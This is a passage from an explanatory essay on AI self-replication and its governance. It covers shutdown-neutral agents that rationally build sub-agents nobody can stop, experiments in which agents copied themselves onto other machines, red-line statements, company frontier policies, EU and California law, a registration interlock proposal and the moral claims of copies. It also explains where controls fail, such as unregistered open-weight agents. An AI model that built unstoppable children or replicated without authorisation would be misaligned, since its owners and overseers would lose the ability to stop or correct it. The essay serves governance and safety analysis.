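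| | Earned if shut down at noon | Earned if shut down at five |
|---|---|---|
| No child | $10 | $50 |
| A child the owner may stop early | $18 | $90 |
| A child nobody can stop | $20 | $100 |

Building a child that nobody can stop is the best option for both run lengths, so the agent does it. The agent has no reason to protect itself from shutdown, but it has a reason to protect the child, because shutting down the child would reduce the earnings in either case. Thornley notes that his notion of an agent that allows shutdown is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers the sub-agents that an agent creates.

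Supporters concede that it is hard to make such an agent always prefer children that allow shutdown. But they argue that an agent that copies its own weights exactly also copies its neutrality, and that changing the weights without losing ability would take a difficult training process. They also argue that because the agent won't use resources to delay its own shutdown, it won't use them to build a child in secret for that purpose, so people are likely to notice if it builds one.

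The first reply is sound for exact copies but doesn't cover a child that runs on a different model. In Palisade Research's experiments, the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen's weights because they couldn't read their own. A neutral parent could likewise install a model that isn't neutral. The second reply works only if somebody is watching, and it fails if the parent loses nothing by acting in secret.

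Neutrality might not last even in the parent. Suppose somebody has no preference between working as a clown and working as an accountant, whether the accountant's salary is $50,000 or $50,001. They could swap the higher-paid accounting job for the clown job, then swap that for the lower-paid accounting job, and lose a dollar. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with such gaps in their preferences will tend to commit or modify themselves in ways that close the gaps, which would remove the neutrality. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the gaps don't force an agent to follow a plan that is worse than another available plan. If that is right, the agent doesn't need to change itself to avoid such losses, but it may still build a child without the gaps.

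### What outside limits have to supply

Since none of these proposals guarantees a child's limits through the parent's motives alone, something outside the agent has to supply the rest.

The simplest improvement is to make obedient children the easiest kind to build. In the construction example, the agent saved a single point by choosing machines that ignored the button. If the harness attached a stop control to every child automatically, and removing it took extra work, building obedient machines would score 100 and building the others 99, so the same indifferent agent would build the obedient ones. Thornley and Hudson both rely on small disincentives of this kind to discourage agents from interfering with their own shutdown.

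The stop control has to work whichever model the child runs on and however the parent made it, because a guarantee trained into one model's weights doesn't apply to a child that runs on a different model. Control over keys, rented servers and computing power works in all these cases.

The program that checks new children should stay outside the lineage and remain the same for every generation. Then no agent has to vouch for its successor's reasoning, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. L3M's permission check already works this way. It compares a child's grant with its parent's and doesn't consider either agent's intentions. When people replace the checker with a new version, they have to judge the new version themselves.

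A small drawback won't deter an agent that has a strong reason to want children nobody can stop. The limits have to make it impossible for that agent to build such children with the access it has, which will be harder the more capable the agent is.

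## Rules on who may let an AI system reproduce

Since 2017, scientists, campaigners, companies and lawmakers have written rules about AI systems that copy themselves, but they disagree about what to restrict. Some rules restrict the ability to copy, some restrict copying without approval, and others deal only with the harm that might follow.

### Red lines and ordinary sub-agents

The best-known early rule is number 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Claude Code arguably fits this description, because Anthropic designed its sub-agents to start further sub-agents and set no default limit on the total. The principle would permit these sub-agents under strict controls, but it doesn't define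 those controls. It wouldn't cover general-purpose models that can copy themselves although nobody designed them to, such as the Qwen models in Palisade Research's experiments.

A stricter rule came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that four scientists from China and the West started in 2023. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which participants agreed in Beijing, says that AI systems should be unable to replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

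Read literally, the Beijing wording forbids many ordinary sub-agents. A sub-agent often runs on the same model as its parent, so its abilities are similar. The user may have approved it by choosing a tool that starts sub-agents, but the model decides when to start one and no human assists. Anthropic could reply that a sub-agent is part of the existing system and not a new one, and the statement doesn't define "system". But if a person had to assist each time a sub-agent started, sub-agents would be of little use.

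The same wording does not cover some cases that look more dangerous. When GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller Llama model on eight simulated household devices, the installed model was neither a copy of GLM-5.2 nor similar to it in ability. The Beijing participants' separate line against autonomous cyberattacks covers only attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.

It also matters whether a rule concerns a system's abilities or its conduct. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. That line concerns conduct, while the Beijing line concerns ability. Eleven of the 32 systems the Fudan group tested could copy themselves without human help, so they had crossed the Beijing line. The tests didn't show any system crossing the Forum's line, because the researchers had asked for the copies.

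Two later campaigns also call for limits on AI systems' ability to replicate. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers don't endorse particular lines, but one of their examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation. They attribute this example to the consensus among Chinese and American scientists, but omit its requirement for "assistance". Without that requirement, a user could authorise a whole tree of sub-agents in advance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers range from Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, would bar anyone from designing AI systems that can self-replicate, even with human approval.

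| Statement | What it restricts | What makes copying acceptable | Ordinary sub-agents, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Systems designed to multiply rapidly | Strict safety and control measures | Allowed under controls |
| IDAIS, 2024 | The ability to make copies or systems at least as capable | Human approval and assistance | Forbidden if the model starts them by itself |
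| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Unauthorised copying | Authorisation | Allowed if choosing the tool counts as authorisation |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Building or deploying systems that can copy themselves unauthorised | Explicit human authorisation | Allowed if the harness enforces the authorisation |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | Designing systems so that they can self-replicate | Nothing | Forbidden if they can start more like themselves |

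None of the five rules sets a maximum number of copies or an end date, and none covers what the copies may pass on when they reproduce. An owner could therefore approve a lineage that never stops growing and still comply with the authorisation rules.

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) says that no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems, and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. A similar rule for replication would not restrict ordinary sub-agents, since the user can stop them, but would apply to copies that nobody can reach. It would also put the duty on organisations and governments, which can obey a rule or face penalties for breaking it.

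### What the companies' own rules cover

Pan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level of risk. This description fits early versions of the companies' policies better than the current ones.

Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk in its model autonomy category. OpenAI promised not to continue developing a model that remained at the critical level after safeguards. In April 2025 the company moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of research categories, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer determines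 whether OpenAI may release a model.

OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. That category covers part of the problem of uncontrolled replication, because an agent that spreads without permission usually has to break into machines. It wouldn't cover an agent that rents servers with its owner's login.

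Anthropic originally required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for models able to replicate and adapt autonomously. It had promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this requirement with a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't require ASL-3.

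The version in force from 8 July 2026 has four thresholds, none of them about replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Three months later, Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate by the end of the year.

Google DeepMind's policy changed in the same direction. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level and added one for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. The September 2025 version has no replication level either.

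The companies relaxed their rules on replication while models were getting better at it. A good argument for this is that replication takes only everyday coding skills, and the harm depends on what the copies then do, which the companies' other thresholds partly cover. But replication also affects whether anyone can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. The argument for a replication threshold is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and the best of those come from developers that these three policies don't bind.

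### What the law requires

The main AI laws in the European Union and California don't prohibit self-replication as such. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions models "making copies of themselves" in recital 110, but recitals explain a law and impose no duties. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists the capability to self-replicate as a possible source of systemic risk, and self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. Developers who sign the chapter have to assess the risk of losing control. They must also report a serious security breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights to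 an outside system. The code doesn't limit how many copies a model may make.

The duties may also not apply to the models that have copied themselves most successfully. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 62 trillion tokens of training text, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 that copied itself across three continents could therefore be below the threshold, although the European Commission can designate such models individually.

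California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user. That risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so one unwanted copy on a rented server would fall far short.

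GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for these laws, but the laws also influence company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines language from the European code and the Californian Act in its definition of losing control, which includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user.

Older laws against computer crime apply to a person who spreads a self-copying program. A jury convicted Robert Morris in 1990 for releasing his worm, and an appeals court held the next year that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access computers without authorisation, not that he intended damage. An agent that spreads without being asked is a harder case, because its owner may have intended neither the access nor the damage. Blycha and colleagues add that a court must first establish who employed the agent, and may have to do so long after the event. California's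 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November 2026, will test a different basis for liability, which is whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

### Registration at birth

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a register, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), intended to identify the responsible person before anything goes wrong. Every agent has an entry that links it to a person or company. A program outside the agent, the "legal interlock", checks the agent's actions against legal terms written in a form that software can apply.

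Suppose the OpenClaw owner used this system. She would write a policy allowing her agent one copy and no grandchildren, on servers from one named company, for 30 days and at most $6. When the agent requested the copy, the interlock would check the request against the policy. If the request passed, the copy would immediately be registered under its parent's entry, with a credential derived from the parent's. The interlock would reject any request from the copy to make a copy of its own.

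The policy has to exist in advance because people can't approve copies as fast as they are made. If a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each child in the tree of 8,421 agents described earlier, the reviews would take about 70 hours. AULA therefore keeps the Beijing statement's requirement for explicit human approval but applies it to the shape of the whole lineage, and it drops the requirement for assistance. Legislation would set minimum requirements for registration, and each organisation could add stricter ones.

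Spending ceilings also limit the lineage. A registered agent gets its computing power, payments and data through actions that the interlock checks, so a ceiling on its spending also limits what it can spend on children. Another ceiling applies to the combined spending of all its descendants. If an agent suddenly starts replicating in an unusual pattern, the interlock can restrict its permissions before it breaks any rule.

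Larger lineages also refer more decisions to their owner. If each of 200 agents refers two decisions a day, she has 400 to make each day. AULA therefore limits the rate of referrals for the lineage as a whole. When referrals exceed that limit, the interlock narrows what the agents may do or suspends replication until she has caught up.

The terms can make the owner liable for any child her agent creates without registering it, which gives her a reason to watch for unregistered children. They can also require registered agents to report any unregistered ones they meet. The interlock won't pass on messages or payments for an unregistered child, so a registered parent can't use it to communicate or pay on the child's behalf.

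#### An agent that never registers

If somebody downloads an open-weight model and starts an agent without registering it, no interlock checks what the agent does and no policy limits its children. AULA affects the agent only when it deals with somebody who asks for a credential. If it tries to open a bank account or buy an airline ticket, for example, the business can refuse. This would seriously hinder a self-funding agent like those in the Automaton project if enough customers, hosting companies and payment services asked for credentials. It would have little effect on an agent that takes over badly secured machines, as in Palisade's experiments, because such an agent needs no account with anybody.

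Liability rules have the same gap. If a registered agent has an unregistered child, the parent's entry shows who must pay. If the founder never registered, the court has no entry to consult and must again search for a person to hold liable. Strict liability could even discourage registration, because an owner who expects to pay for her agent's mistakes has a reason not to register. Blycha and colleagues propose making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That would work on companies, which have customers and premises, but it would do little to stop somebody who has neither and wants to release a replicator.

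The proposal is also still untested, and Blycha and colleagues leave the study of its effects to later simulations. It looks most useful for the many companies that want to let their agents create other agents and need to know who will be accountable for the new ones.

### If the copies have moral claims

AULA registers agents as legal objects, so its rules don't need to address what an agent might be owed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom address this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), arguing that limits on reproduction might be necessary even if some digital minds had interests that mattered as much as human interests.

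1. Some digital minds might have a moral claim to the resources they need to live.
2. A digital mind could copy itself as fast as hardware became available, while human populations take decades to double.
3. Each copy would have the same claim as the original.
4. The total claims could therefore outgrow any fixed supply of resources.
5. A society that guaranteed every mind enough to live on would have to limit how many minds came into existence.

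Suppose a public fund can support a million digital minds, and a single mind starts doubling every day. After 20 days there are 1,048,576, more than the fund can support. Human societies can let people have children freely and still promise to support every child partly because people reproduce slowly. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that copies could compete for work until wages fell close to the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on.

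A critic can reply that scarcity justifies limiting what minds may claim from the fund, but not how many children they may have. If every parent had to support its children out of its own share, a mind could have as many children as it liked without taking anything from the others. Nobody would need the power to ration births, and there are good reasons to fear that power. Governments have sterilised people by force, citing scarce resources, and humans deciding how many digital minds may exist would have an interest in keeping the number low.

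This is a strong objection, but it doesn't remove the need for a limit. A child that starts with a tenth of what it needs never agreed to the division, and it has as good a claim to support as any other mind. The others would have to support it or let it stop running. Somebody would therefore have to check before each birth that the parent could provide for the child. That check is still a limit on reproduction, though it could apply equally to every kind of mind. Even copies that support themselves could drive down wages.

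If AI systems have interests that matter morally, that changes which controls on their reproduction are acceptable. Preventing a copy differs little from deleting it an hour later if the copy has no interests. If it does have interests, deleting it might be a grave wrong, while preventing it leaves nobody worse off. Limits on making copies would then be much easier to defend than expiry dates and stop orders, unless people could pause a copy and keep its files so that it could resume later. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would avoid the problem by ruling out the design of AI systems that deserve personhood, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a system does.
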